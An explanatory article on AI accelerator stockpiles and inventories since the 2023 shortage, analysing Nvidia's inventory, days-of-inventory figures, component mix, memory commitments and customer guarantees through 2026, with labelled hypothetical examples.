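# AI chip stockpiling and the state of accelerator inventories after the shortage

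## What counts as an AI chip inventory

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best-known kind, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same work. Accelerators have been scarce for most of the time since 2023, when demand for AI exceeded the capacity to make them. A buyer who has waited eleven months for a delivery has good reason to order earlier and order more next time. By late 2026, this raised the questions of whether the industry had rebuilt its stocks, who held them, and how much computing power they could add for frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models.

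"Inventory" means different things across the AI chip industry. A chip maker's accountants use it for parts and unsold goods, a data centre manager may use it for racks that have arrived but do not yet work, and a reseller uses it for servers without a buyer. One accelerator can pass through all three states within a few months, so anyone who adds up figures from different companies and dates can easily count it more than once.

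### From wafer to user

Nvidia designs its accelerators but relies on other companies to make them. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the main ones: Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC make the silicon wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory; and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products.

A wafer still in production belongs to the manufacturer, TSMC. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip production from company accounts and industry reports, assumes that a chip enters Nvidia's books when TSMC hands over the finished silicon. Testing the wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks. Meanwhile, Nvidia buys high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that will sit beside the processor and feed it data. Nvidia can hold these stacks in inventory before there are processors to attach them to.

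Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin silicon layer that carries the dense wiring between them. Because TSMC also does this step, Nvidia can own an accelerator for weeks while TSMC still holds it. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks.

Epoch AI estimates that the wafer is completed about 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that packaging starts about 8 weeks before the sale. For an accelerator sold at the end of June, the wafer was therefore finished in mid-April and went into packaging around the start of May. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the logic die, the part that computes, is made about 16 weeks before shipment. Much of the difference is probably because the 10-week figure counts only from the wafer's completion.

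Nvidia sells its products as whole racks, subsystems or single modules, and its direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors. These companies often own the hardware only briefly and on someone else's behalf. For example, in fiscal 2026, which ended in late January 2026, Nvidia attributed 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers to end customers in the United States and Europe.

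The server builder delivers racks to a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google), to a neocloud (a smaller cloud company, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rents out accelerators), or to a company with its own data centre. The new owner then has to house the racks, power them, cool them and connect them to a network. A company that buys servers for its own use records them as equipment, because inventory means goods for sale or for making into goods for sale. Racks stored in a hyperscaler's warehouse therefore don't appear in any company's inventory figure.

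The user at the end of the chain may own no chips. Frontier developers do much of their work under contracts for computing time on accelerators that a cloud company owns and hosts.

Google and Amazon design their own accelerators. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Google buys its TPUs from the chip company Broadcom, which handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Amazon designs Trainium in its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, with help from outside firms. Neither company reports a separate stock of accelerators, and Epoch AI assumes for its estimates that the finished chips go straight into use. It acknowledges that this probably understates what the two companies hold, especially memory bought before packaging. Totals based on published inventories therefore mostly cover Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD.

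You and colleagues also warn that their estimates for AMD count chips sold, which may not yet be running. Similarly, in early January 2026 they could not confirm that Amazon was operating a million Trainium2 chips at its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, but they thought it very likely that Amazon had already acquired that many, since installation takes time.

### Four things that look like a stockpile

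Most of the hardware between the factory and the user is there because production and delivery take time. *Working stock* is the material a company needs on hand to keep production and deliveries moving. *Pipeline stock* consists of accelerators that are finished or sold but still being shipped, being installed or waiting to be connected. A *stockpile* is stock held beyond those needs as insurance against shortages, price rises or trade restrictions. A *purchase commitment* is a contract to buy parts or capacity later, and it becomes inventory only when the goods arrive. These definitions are hard to apply to real cases.

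Memory can be either working stock or a stockpile. A maker must have HBM in hand before packaging can begin, so some of it is always waiting. The portion for the next packaging run is working stock, and whatever Nvidia bought early for fear of finding none later is a stockpile. No published figure separates the two. In dating the raw materials that Nvidia held in January 2026, Epoch AI assigned 30% of them to purchases in the third quarter of 2025. On that assumption, some memory had been in stock for almost four months, which is a long time for a part in short supply. Nvidia stated in its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* that it had secured inventory and capacity for demand "beyond the next several quarters". This suggests that some of its inventory is a stockpile, though the phrase covers both goods in stock and supply commitments.

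A cloud company may have paid for a rack that stands in a finished hall with no electricity. Nvidia has booked the sale, but the owner cannot use the rack. If the hall has a connection date and the rack arrived on the builders' planned schedule, it is pipeline stock, however long the utility takes. An identical rack belongs in a stockpile if its owner took delivery with no site in prospect because it expected prices to rise or supply to run out. Since the distinction depends on the buyer's plans, outsiders have to infer it from clues such as building permits, grid agreements and the time since delivery.

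Chipmakers can also accumulate finished chips for reasons that have little to do with caution. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200s, an earlier-generation accelerator, at the end of 2025, and thinks the company probably meant them for China once exports were allowed. They count as a stockpile under the definition here because they were held longer than production required and nobody was installing them, although Nvidia was betting on export approval more than insuring itself against a shortage. Such a stockpile can also be sold off faster than most, since other buyers could use the chips.

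Purchase commitments cause the most confusion because the sums are so large. In January 2026 Nvidia listed $95.2 billion of supply-related commitments separately from $21.4 billion of inventory. By November its supply commitments had reached $390 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). None of these commitments are chips in stock. Prepayments are harder to classify because the buyer has already spent the money. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, for supply that will come in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia has paid for a claim on future output from factories that are still expanding, which nobody could use to train a model this year.

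Commitments can still turn into unwanted stock, because orders that a chipmaker cannot cancel keep arriving after demand has gone. When the US government required a licence in April 2025 for exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory it already held and for obligations to purchase more.

### Dollars, chips and days

Company accounts give inventory in dollars, which is a poor guide on its own. The usual correction compares the stock with the pace at which the company uses it up:

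days of inventory = (inventory ÷ the quarter's cost of sales) × days in the quarter

The divisor is the cost of goods sold, because companies record inventory at cost. You et al. estimate that a B200, a newer Nvidia accelerator, costs around $6,000 to produce, while the older H100 sold for more than $20,000. Dividing inventory recorded at cost by revenue would therefore make it look far too small.

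An invented maker shows the effect of growth, with quarters of 91 days.

| Quarter | Inventory | Cost of sales | Days of inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 billion | $10 billion | 91 |
| A year later, sales doubled | $20 billion | $20 billion | 91 |
| A year later, sales up two and a half times | $20 billion | $25 billion | 73 |

In both later cases, the dollar value of the maker's inventory has doubled, so a headline about record inventory would be accurate. But in one case the inventory would last exactly as long as before, and in the other it would run out sooner.

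The dollar value of an inventory can also double while the number of chips stays the same. Suppose the maker holds a million accelerators that cost $5,000 each, and a year later holds a million that cost $10,000 each because they carry more memory and the memory is more expensive. Its inventory has grown from $5 billion to $10 billion, but if it still sells a million a quarter, its days of inventory stay the same. Something like this has happened in practice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts HBM's share of component cost at roughly half at the start of 2024 and about two-thirds at the end of 2025. The H100 equivalent is a better unit for questions about computing power. It expresses a stock as the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

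The days figure also has weaknesses. It is based on past cost of sales, so if the maker in the table's middle row expects that cost to reach $25 billion next quarter, its 91 days of stock will last only 73. Write-downs distort the figure too. If a maker holds $12 billion of stock against $10 billion of quarterly costs, it has 109 days of inventory. If it then writes off $2 billion of chips it cannot sell, inventory falls to $10 billion, the loss normally raises cost of sales to $12 billion, and the figure drops to 76 days, even though the maker still has all the chips.

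In Epoch AI's calendar, Nvidia holds the silicon for about ten weeks before sale and the memory for at least eight. A maker that kept no spare parts and sold every accelerator on the day it was finished would therefore still show about two months of inventory on those components. Days of inventory point to a stockpile only if they are well above that level or rising.

### The shortage since 2023

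The accelerator shortage is separate from the general chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, which held up cars, games consoles and other products. For some chipmakers, that earlier shortage had turned into a surplus, and ordinary memory was piling up just as accelerators ran short. The investor Tomasz Tunguz notes that memory companies entered 2023 with a glut that cost the industry more than $20 billion and forced some of them to cut wafer production by up to 40%.

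The 2023 shortage was mainly in packaging. TrendForce's *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained* (2023) reports that Charlie Boyle, an Nvidia vice president, blamed packaging rather than wafer production or a misjudgement of demand. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, agreed a month later, saying that the company could meet about 80% of its customers' needs for CoWoS packaging and that he expected the shortage to ease in a year and a half (Shilov, *TSMC*, 2023). Buyers of the H100, then the most sought-after accelerator, waited up to eleven months.

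In early 2024, the H100's lead time, the gap between order and delivery, fell from 8–11 months to 3–4 months, according to UBS figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024) reports that some customers began reselling H100s they had bought in bulk. The wait soon fell to 8–12 weeks, and Klotz, in *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*, thought that at that rate it might disappear by the end of the year.

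The queue for one product had shortened, but the packaging capacity behind all such products remained tight. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. Packaging constraints eased during 2025, close to Liu's timetable, but by then high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had become the limit. In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the company's results announcement that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025).

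Accelerators remained scarce through 2026, but the causes shifted. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a TrendForce projection that the CoWoS shortfall would narrow from about 20% early in the year to about 10% at its end. It adds that accelerator lead times had not eased, because memory was now the main constraint. Electricity also became a limit. Tunguz reports waits of nearly three years for the large transformers that data centres need, and says two leading gas turbine makers are sold out through 2029. In September 2026, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia had indicated production could fall short of its customers' needs by roughly $100 billion the following year.

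Then, in late November 2026, reports about supply began to conflict. *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) cited figures from Taiwan's *Commercial Times* that put the wait for new orders at 26 to 40 weeks for the B300, one of Nvidia's leading accelerators, and 14 to 26 weeks for the GB300, the rack-scale version. At about the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

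### Three tests of recovery

Whether stocks have "recovered" depends on what one measures, and three measures are in common use, often without anyone saying which.

The *stock test* is whether makers hold more days of inventory than they did before. It has the firmest data because listed companies publish the figures every quarter. However, scarcity can also raise inventory. A maker with plenty of processors but too little memory cannot complete its products, so its half-finished stock grows. Nvidia names missing components as a risk to its sales. The make-up of the stock therefore matters as much as its size, because only the finished part could reach a customer soon.

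Under the *wait test*, stocks have recovered when a new buyer can get accelerators without a delay that is long compared with production time. If about 16 weeks pass between making the logic die and shipping the accelerator, a maker that starts work when an order arrives needs about that long to fill it. The waits of 8 to 12 weeks in 2024 were shorter, so those orders must have been filled from stock or from chips already in production. A 40-week wait for a B300 means there is a queue, but 14 weeks, the low end of the GB300's range, hardly suggests one.

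The answer also depends on the buyer. By 2024, a modest order of H100s had become easy to fill. But Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them* describes delays of several months for companies building their own language models, because they needed tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once. The test failed for these companies, which were the buyers that mattered for the supply of frontier training compute.

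The *rent test* is whether the rental rate, the price of using one accelerator for one hour, still includes a scarcity premium, meaning anything above what the owner needs to cover its costs and earn an ordinary return. In an invented example, an accelerator with its share of the server costs $40,000, lasts four years and is rented 80% of the time. That makes about 28,000 paid hours, or $1.43 an hour. Power, space, staff and a normal profit add perhaps 90 cents, for a total of about $2.33. At a rent of $2.30 there is no premium, and at $5 the premium is more than half the price. The rent has to be compared with cost, because a fall from last year's rent may only mean that a faster model has come out and made the old one worth less.

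Rents and lead times can move in different directions because rents are for machines running today, while lead times are for machines not yet built. Orders from an earlier panic can all arrive within a few months, fill the rental market and push rents down, while the newest model remains sold out well into the next year. The reports of November 2026 fit that pattern, since Faisal describes shipments on existing orders as mostly on schedule, with only the new queue growing. The reverse can happen if power is the limit, since a buyer may get its chips promptly but have no power to run them, and rents stay high on the machines that do run.

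## Chips held by chip makers and server builders

Nvidia's inventory tripled from $10.1 billion in January 2025 to $31.6 billion in July 2026. By the stock test, this is a recovery only if inventory grew faster than sales. It did until October 2025, but since then the two have grown at about the same pace. By July 2026, Nvidia also held far more parts and fewer finished products than a year earlier.

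### Nvidia's inventory in dollars and days

Nvidia's inventory rose from $10.1 billion in January 2025 to $19.8 billion in October 2025, according to a summary of the company's October filing by Game Industry Library (2025). The financial data site OpenCapital lists $11.3 billion for April 2025. Nvidia's cash-flow statement shows that inventory grew by $4.9 billion in the first half of that fiscal year, which implies a balance of about $15.0 billion in July 2025. The company reported $25.8 billion for April 2026.

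Calculating days of inventory also requires the cost of sales, which Nvidia (2026) listed for several quarters in its August 2026 results announcement. For the other quarters, it can be calculated from revenue and gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of sales. For the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* gives revenue of $57.0 billion and a gross margin of 73.4%. Cost of sales was therefore 26.6% of revenue, or $15.2 billion. At that rate, Nvidia's $19.8 billion of inventory would have lasted 119 days.

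The January 2025 row is an estimate. Nvidia (2026) reported in February 2026 that quarterly revenue had risen 73% in a year to $68.1 billion, which implies about $39.4 billion a year earlier. The range in the table assumes a gross margin of 73% to 75%, which was typical for Nvidia at the time.

| Quarter ending | Inventory | Cost of sales | Days of inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $10.1 billion | $9.8–10.6 billion | 86–93 |
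| April 2025 | $11.3 billion | $17.4 billion | 59 |
| April 2025, leaving the H20 charge out of costs | $11.3 billion | $12.9 billion | 80 |
| July 2025 | $15.0 billion | $12.9 billion | 106 |
| October 2025 | $19.8 billion | $15.2 billion | 119 |
| January 2026 | $21.4 billion | $17.0 billion | 114 |
| April 2026 | $25.8 billion | $20.5 billion | 115 |
| July 2026 | $31.6 billion | $24.1 billion | 119 |

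Nvidia's inventory nearly doubled between January and October 2025, while its cost of sales grew by about half. If Nvidia had stayed at 90 days of inventory, it would have held about $15 billion in October, so nearly $5 billion of the increase went beyond the growth in sales. From October 2025 to July 2026, inventory and cost of sales grew at almost the same rate, 60% and 59%.

Dividing instead by the following quarter's cost of sales, to allow for growth, gives about 71 days for January 2025 (again leaving out the H20 charge), 106 for October 2025 and 98 for July 2026. By this measure, inventory still rose relative to sales in 2025 but has since fallen slightly.

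*Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports revenue of $115.844 billion for the quarter to October 2026. At Nvidia's reported gross margin of 74.8%, cost of sales was about $29.2 billion. Inventory would have had to grow to about $38 billion to stay at 119 days, so even a record balance below that would cover fewer days. The next quarter, ending in January 2027, has 14 weeks, so days of inventory should be calculated using 98 days instead of the usual 91.

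### The H20 write-down

The figure for April 2025 is low, at 59 days, because a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, Nvidia's chip for China, cut the recorded stock and raised the quarter's cost of sales. Removing the charge from costs raises the figure to 80 days.

Between a third and a half of the $4.5 billion H20 charge was for inventory that Nvidia already had, and the rest was for goods it had agreed to buy but had not yet received. In the six months to July 2025, the company recorded $3.2 billion of provisions against inventory of all kinds, of which $886 million fell in the second quarter. That leaves about $2.3 billion for the first quarter, when it took the H20 charge, so at least $2.2 billion of the charge must have been for orders. Nvidia's losses on purchase obligations were about $3 billion that quarter, which implies that at least $1.5 billion of the charge was for stock on hand.

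With the written-off H20 stock added back at cost, Nvidia had between 90 and 96 days of inventory in April 2025, about as much as in January or slightly more. The published figure leaves out that stock, which makes it look as if the company was running short.

These chips worked, and accelerators were scarce almost everywhere. But Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within earlier American export limits, and customers outside China could buy faster products. In the following quarter, the company reversed $180 million of the charge, or 4% of the total, as companies do when they sell goods they had written down. A finished accelerator can therefore be nearly worthless to its owner even during a shortage if the customers it was made for cannot buy it.

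### Parts, half-built products and finished goods

Nvidia divides its inventory into raw materials, work in process and finished goods. Raw materials are parts it has not yet started to use, such as memory awaiting packaging. Work in process covers everything between the first production step and the final test. Nvidia (2026) gave the following split in its quarterly filing for July 2026. The days of inventory are calculated from the cost of sales in the table above.

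| | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion (20 days) | $11.3 billion (43 days) |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion (47 days) | $13.4 billion (51 days) |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion (47 days) | $6.9 billion (26 days) |

Total inventory hardly changed when measured in days of sales, but the stock that Nvidia could ship at once fell by almost half. The change is larger over a full year. Hsiao (2026) calculates in *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* that raw materials and work in process rose from 42% of inventory in July 2025 to 78% in July 2026. The remaining 58% in July 2025 was finished goods, worth about $8.7 billion, or 61 days of sales. A year later Nvidia had only 26 days' worth of finished goods, even though its total inventory had more than doubled.

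Even those 26 days include some graphics cards for PCs and products that do not compute, such as network switches. Not every finished accelerator is for sale to every buyer, either. The January 2026 figure probably included the roughly 700,000 H200s that Epoch AI believes Nvidia was keeping for China. If each cost $3,000 to make, half of what You and colleagues estimate for the newer B200, they would account for about $2.1 billion, or 11 of the 47 days. Part of the later fall in finished goods may have occurred because those chips were no longer counted in Nvidia's inventory.

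Work in process changed least. It stands at 51 days, close to the eight weeks that Epoch AI allows for packaging, final assembly and testing, so most of it looks like working stock. It should become finished products within about two months if no components are missing.

A stockpile is most likely to be in raw materials. Nvidia held about 18 days' worth in April 2025 (leaving the H20 charge out of costs) and 20 in January 2026. By April 2026 it held $6.65 billion of them, according to OpenCapital's *Raw materials*. That was 30 days' worth, and by July it held 43. At 20 days' worth, Nvidia would have held $5 billion to $6 billion less in July, depending on whether one uses that quarter's pace of sales or the next quarter's. That difference is a reasonable upper estimate of what the company added as insurance between January and July. None of it is computing power yet, because the parts still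 need processors and at least eight weeks of production.

Hsiao attributes the increase in Nvidia's raw materials between January and July 2026 to memory, though Nvidia does not publish how much of its raw material is memory. Hsiao says the company commits to scarce memory well before it needs it and pays the higher cost several quarters before its own price increases take effect. Some of the increase may therefore reflect higher prices rather than more parts.

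### Stock for a new product

A product launch can raise inventory even when customers want every chip. Suppose a hypothetical maker sells 100,000 accelerators a week and each spends ten weeks in inventory before sale, so it holds a million. Ten weeks before launching a new model, it starts making 100,000 of those a week without cutting production of the old one. On launch day it holds two million chips, and its days of inventory have doubled from 70 to 140. A quarter later it still holds two million, but it is selling 200,000 a week, so its days of inventory are back to 70.

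Nvidia launched Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the B300, during 2025. Nvidia's inventory rose from 80 days in April to 119 in October. High inventory can evidently coincide with unmet demand, because the announcement of the October results quoted Huang as saying that Blackwell sales were "off the charts" and cloud GPUs were sold out.

Vera Rubin, the next generation, may account for roughly 8 to 15 of the 119 days. Shilov reports that it brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, which began at the end of July 2026. At Nvidia's average margin, those products cost about $5 billion to make. Epoch AI's ten-week estimate implies that the silicon for everything sold before early October was already on Nvidia's books on 26 July. Sales usually start slowly and climb, so perhaps $2 billion to $4 billion of the July inventory was Vera Rubin hardware for the coming quarter.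 The formula counts that hardware as inventory but includes no Vera Rubin sales to set against it.

In an announcement that TechPowerUp reprinted as *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, Nvidia called this the fastest product ramp in its history. The company expected revenue of about $130 billion the following quarter, so it would need even more parts and unfinished racks by the end of October.

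Launches do not fully explain Nvidia's inventory levels, however. In the invented example, days of inventory return to their old level once the new product is selling. Nvidia's fell only from 119 to 114 after Blackwell Ultra and stayed well above the 80 to 90 of early 2025. One possible reason is that Nvidia introduces a new generation every year, so it is always preparing for the next. Another is that by the spring of 2026 it was buying parts early, and these replaced the finished goods it had sold.

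### Rising inventory as a warning

Investors commonly treat growing inventory as a bad sign, because unsold goods pile up when demand weakens. OpenCapital reports that Nvidia's inventory grew 127.6% in the year to April 2026 and says the increase "may warrant attention". It explains that rising inventory relative to sales "may indicate slowing demand or overproduction", which is a standard explanation of the measure and not an analysis of Nvidia. On its raw materials page, OpenCapital suggests that high levels may instead be a hedge against shortages.

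The comparison with April 2025 also exaggerates the change, because the H20 write-down had just reduced the balance. With the H20 charge included, days of inventory appear to have almost doubled, from 59 to 115. Without the charge, they rose from 80 to 115, which is still a large increase, and all of it had happened by October 2025.

Nvidia's management describes the same build-up as preparation. When announcing the July 2026 results, Huang said that "demand is accelerating", and Nvidia said in its filing that it had secured supply and critical components for the next several years, mostly through purchase commitments. A chip seller can be expected to say this, but several figures support it.

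Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the quarter to October 2026 and reported $115.8 billion. In those three months it shipped goods that cost $29.2 billion to make, almost as much as its entire July inventory. It held $2.8 billion in advance payments from customers in July, up from $160 million in January. It also wrote off a smaller share of its stock, with provisions of $784 million in the July 2026 quarter, or 2.5% of inventory, compared with 5.9% a year earlier.

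Provisions are the weakest of these signs because they depend on Nvidia's own forecast of demand. A company that overestimates its future sales will also set aside too little for goods it cannot sell, and will correct the shortfall late. The fall in finished goods is stronger evidence. Finished accelerators should have been piling up at Nvidia if demand for current products had weakened by July, unless customers were taking chips they did not need.

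Nvidia's receivables, the money that customers owe for goods already delivered, rose by $22.3 billion in the July quarter, while revenue rose by $14.6 billion. Receivables grew from about 45 days of revenue to 60. Five direct customers owed 70% of the total. Payment is normally due soon after delivery, but Nvidia gives some financially strong customers between 90 days and a year, to help them with large data-centre projects. Longer credit is a sensible way to sell to builders of very large sites and does not mean that customers are failing to pay, but it lets them take delivery earlier than they otherwise would. It also moves chips out of Nvidia's inventory before the buyer has paid or the data centre is ready.

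### AMD and the server builders

AMD's inventory figures are less informative about AI chips because the company reports a single total for all its products, including processors for PCs, servers and games consoles. A rise could come from a new console or a slow season for laptops. Cost of sales also covers all these products, so AMD's days of inventory are an average over products with different production times and customers. AMD's launches also raise stock ahead of sales, for the same reason as Nvidia's.

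Dell, Supermicro, Foxconn (the trading name of Hon Hai) and Quanta matter more to the count because they can hold accelerators that Nvidia has already recorded as sold. Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own names, while Foxconn and Quanta build many of the machines that cloud companies specify themselves. All four also make or sell other equipment, and Foxconn's largest customer has long been Apple, so their total inventories don't show how many AI chips they hold.

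Even an exact dollar figure for AI servers would need converting before it could be compared with Nvidia's inventory. Nvidia values its stock at what it paid to make it, while a server builder records a chip at the price it paid Nvidia. At a gross margin of 75%, an accelerator that costs Nvidia $10,000 to produce sells for $40,000. When Nvidia sells it to Supermicro, the two companies' combined inventory rises by $30,000, although the number of chips is unchanged. A billion dollars of accelerators at a server builder therefore represents about a quarter as many chips as a billion dollars of finished accelerators at Nvidia.

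Inventory labels also differ between companies. A tested accelerator module is a finished good for Nvidia but a raw material for the company that fits it into a server. A server builder with a large stock of "raw materials" may therefore hold thousands of working accelerators that lack only a chassis, cables or cooling, whereas Nvidia's raw materials are at least two months from being a product.

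Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the July 2026 quarter was $89.0 billion, or $6.8 billion a week. If half of those sales went through server builders, and they kept each product for four weeks while they assembled and tested the racks, they would have held almost $14 billion of Nvidia hardware. Valued at Nvidia's cost, that is $3.4 billion, about half the value of Nvidia's own finished goods. Both assumptions are guesses, but they give an idea of how many chips a count based only on Nvidia's accounts could leave out. Nearly all of this would be working and pipeline stock, because a rack takes time to build and test.

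No company counts some of the hardware in these factories as inventory. Nvidia's direct customers include cloud companies and AI model makers, and some of them buy the chips and have a system integrator complete the machines. The integrator holds the accelerators but doesn't own them, and the owner records them as equipment.

A surplus at the server builders would show up in Nvidia's accounts only after a delay. If a customer cancels, the builder is left with a server it has already paid for or owes money on, and Nvidia keeps the revenue from the sale. Finished goods would start to accumulate at Nvidia only when builders cut their next orders. The unsold servers that The Information reported in November 2026 are therefore consistent with the record revenue Nvidia had announced earlier that month.

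## Advance orders for memory and other scarce parts

Nvidia's inventory has grown about as fast as its sales since October 2025, but its orders for future supply have grown several times faster. The amount it had promised its suppliers rose from $50.3 billion that month to $390 billion a year later, according to both Shilov and Schilling, in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. These orders affect how many accelerators Nvidia can build over the next two or three years, and how many unwanted parts it would receive if demand fell, but they don't add to today's stock of chips.

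### How far ahead Nvidia has ordered

Dividing the commitments by the quarter's cost of sales shows roughly how long the ordered supply would last. The April and July 2026 commitment figures come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Cost of sales | Quarters' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.3 |
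| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $17.0 billion | 5.6 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

The supply would last thirteen quarters only if Nvidia stopped growing. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, forecast revenue growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 February 2027. Revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion if the last quarter meets Nvidia's forecast, so 70% growth would raise it to roughly $720 billion. Kress also expected a gross margin of 72% to 73%. Together these figures imply a cost of sales of about $198 billion for the year, or $50 billion a quarter. At that pace, $390 billion of supply would last just under eight quarters.

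Nvidia also published the years in which its July commitments fall due. The right-hand column below is an estimate based on the company's revenue and margin forecasts.

| Period | Due to suppliers | Likely cost of sales |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 to January 2027 | $92 billion | $66 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion | $198 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion | no forecast |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $12 billion | no forecast |

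In July, Nvidia had committed to buying less than half of what it would need for fiscal 2028. Ordering much less would be risky for a company that expects to grow 70% in a year when parts are scarce. The $88 billion for fiscal 2029 is more of a gamble because it depends on sales in 2028 and early 2029, which Nvidia had not forecast.

The $92 billion due by January 2027 is about $26 billion more than the likely cost of the goods Nvidia will sell in those six months. Some of the difference may be prepayments for factory capacity, but any parts that arrive and go unused will add to inventory. Nvidia's stock of parts could therefore rise sharply by early 2027 even if its sales go as planned.

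### How much of it is memory

Nvidia doesn't publish memory's share of its supply commitments, but it attributes their rise from $119 billion to $279 billion "primarily" to memory purchases. In *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, the Yonhap reporter 정 (2026) links the total mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The $160 billion in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* is the quarter's increase in supply commitments of every kind, not a total for memory.

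The published figures imply that memory made up between 29% and 86% of the July total. The lower figure assumes that "primarily" means more than half, so that memory accounted for at least $80 billion of the increase. The upper figure, about $239 billion, assumes that memory accounted for the whole increase and two-thirds of the April commitments. Two-thirds is Epoch AI's estimate of HBM's share of component cost at the end of 2025. The true share is probably in the upper half of the range, since few finance chiefs would write "primarily" for a bare majority.

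Higher prices also account for some of the growth. In August, Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027. She expected this to reduce gross margin from 75% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending January 2027. On revenue of $130 billion, that is an extra cost of $4 billion to $5 billion. The number of memory chips on order has therefore almost certainly grown less than their dollar value, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

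### Commitments to suppliers and guarantees to customers

Some published totals are much larger because they combine Nvidia's orders for parts with its financial support for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* gives a figure that matches the sum of everything Nvidia listed in August:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Supply and capacity | $279 billion |
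| Cloud services, data centre leases, equity investments and capital spending | $87 billion |
| Agreements with AI cloud companies, and leases that Nvidia expects to pass on | $56 billion |
| Guarantees | $108.5 billion |
| Total | $530.5 billion |

Only the first item pays for parts, and only the last consists of guarantees. The same article cites the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that supply commitments rose by almost $250 billion in one quarter, but by Nvidia's own figures, the increase was $160 billion.

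According to Fortune (2026), most of the guaranteed amount supports an Ohio campus that SB Energy is developing, where OpenAI will lease Nvidia hardware. Nvidia has promised up to $105 billion of credit support for the land, power and buildings. The guarantees take effect in phases, and Nvidia expects the first in fiscal 2029. Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays the rent. Another $3.5 billion covers the leases of smaller cloud companies. Nvidia would pay only if a tenant defaulted, and the money would go towards sites, so it would not add to anyone's stock of chips.

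Nvidia also has agreements worth $36 billion with AI cloud companies. It promises to pay for part of a data centre's capacity even if it doesn't use that capacity, which reassures the lenders. In return, it receives a share of the rental income above a minimum.

In November, Shilov put Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. That total most likely leaves out the guarantees, so it probably isn't comparable with the August total of $530 billion, which includes them. Without the guarantees, the August list comes to $422 billion. Replacing its $279 billion of supply commitments with the October figure of $390 billion gives $533 billion, which is close to the November total.

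A slump in demand for AI could still make both the orders and the guarantees costly at once. Nvidia would be receiving parts it could not sell while some of the customers it had backed were struggling to pay their rent. Kress expected about a quarter of Nvidia's business in fiscal 2028 to come from AI developers it would support with its own balance sheet. On revenue of $720 billion, that is about $180 billion.

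### The parts that limit production

An accelerator needs all its parts, so the scarcest one limits how many a maker can finish. If a maker has enough processors for 100,000 accelerators, enough packaging for 90,000 and enough memory for 80,000, it can finish only 80,000. Four parts or production steps have been scarce enough to affect output since 2023.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the hardest of these parts to replace. Each stack consists of many thin chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with vertical wires running through them, and a single faulty layer can ruin the stack. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large volumes. Micron has said that HBM needs about three times as much silicon as standard memory of the same capacity, so each wafer switched to HBM removes about three gigabytes of standard memory for every gigabyte of HBM it adds.

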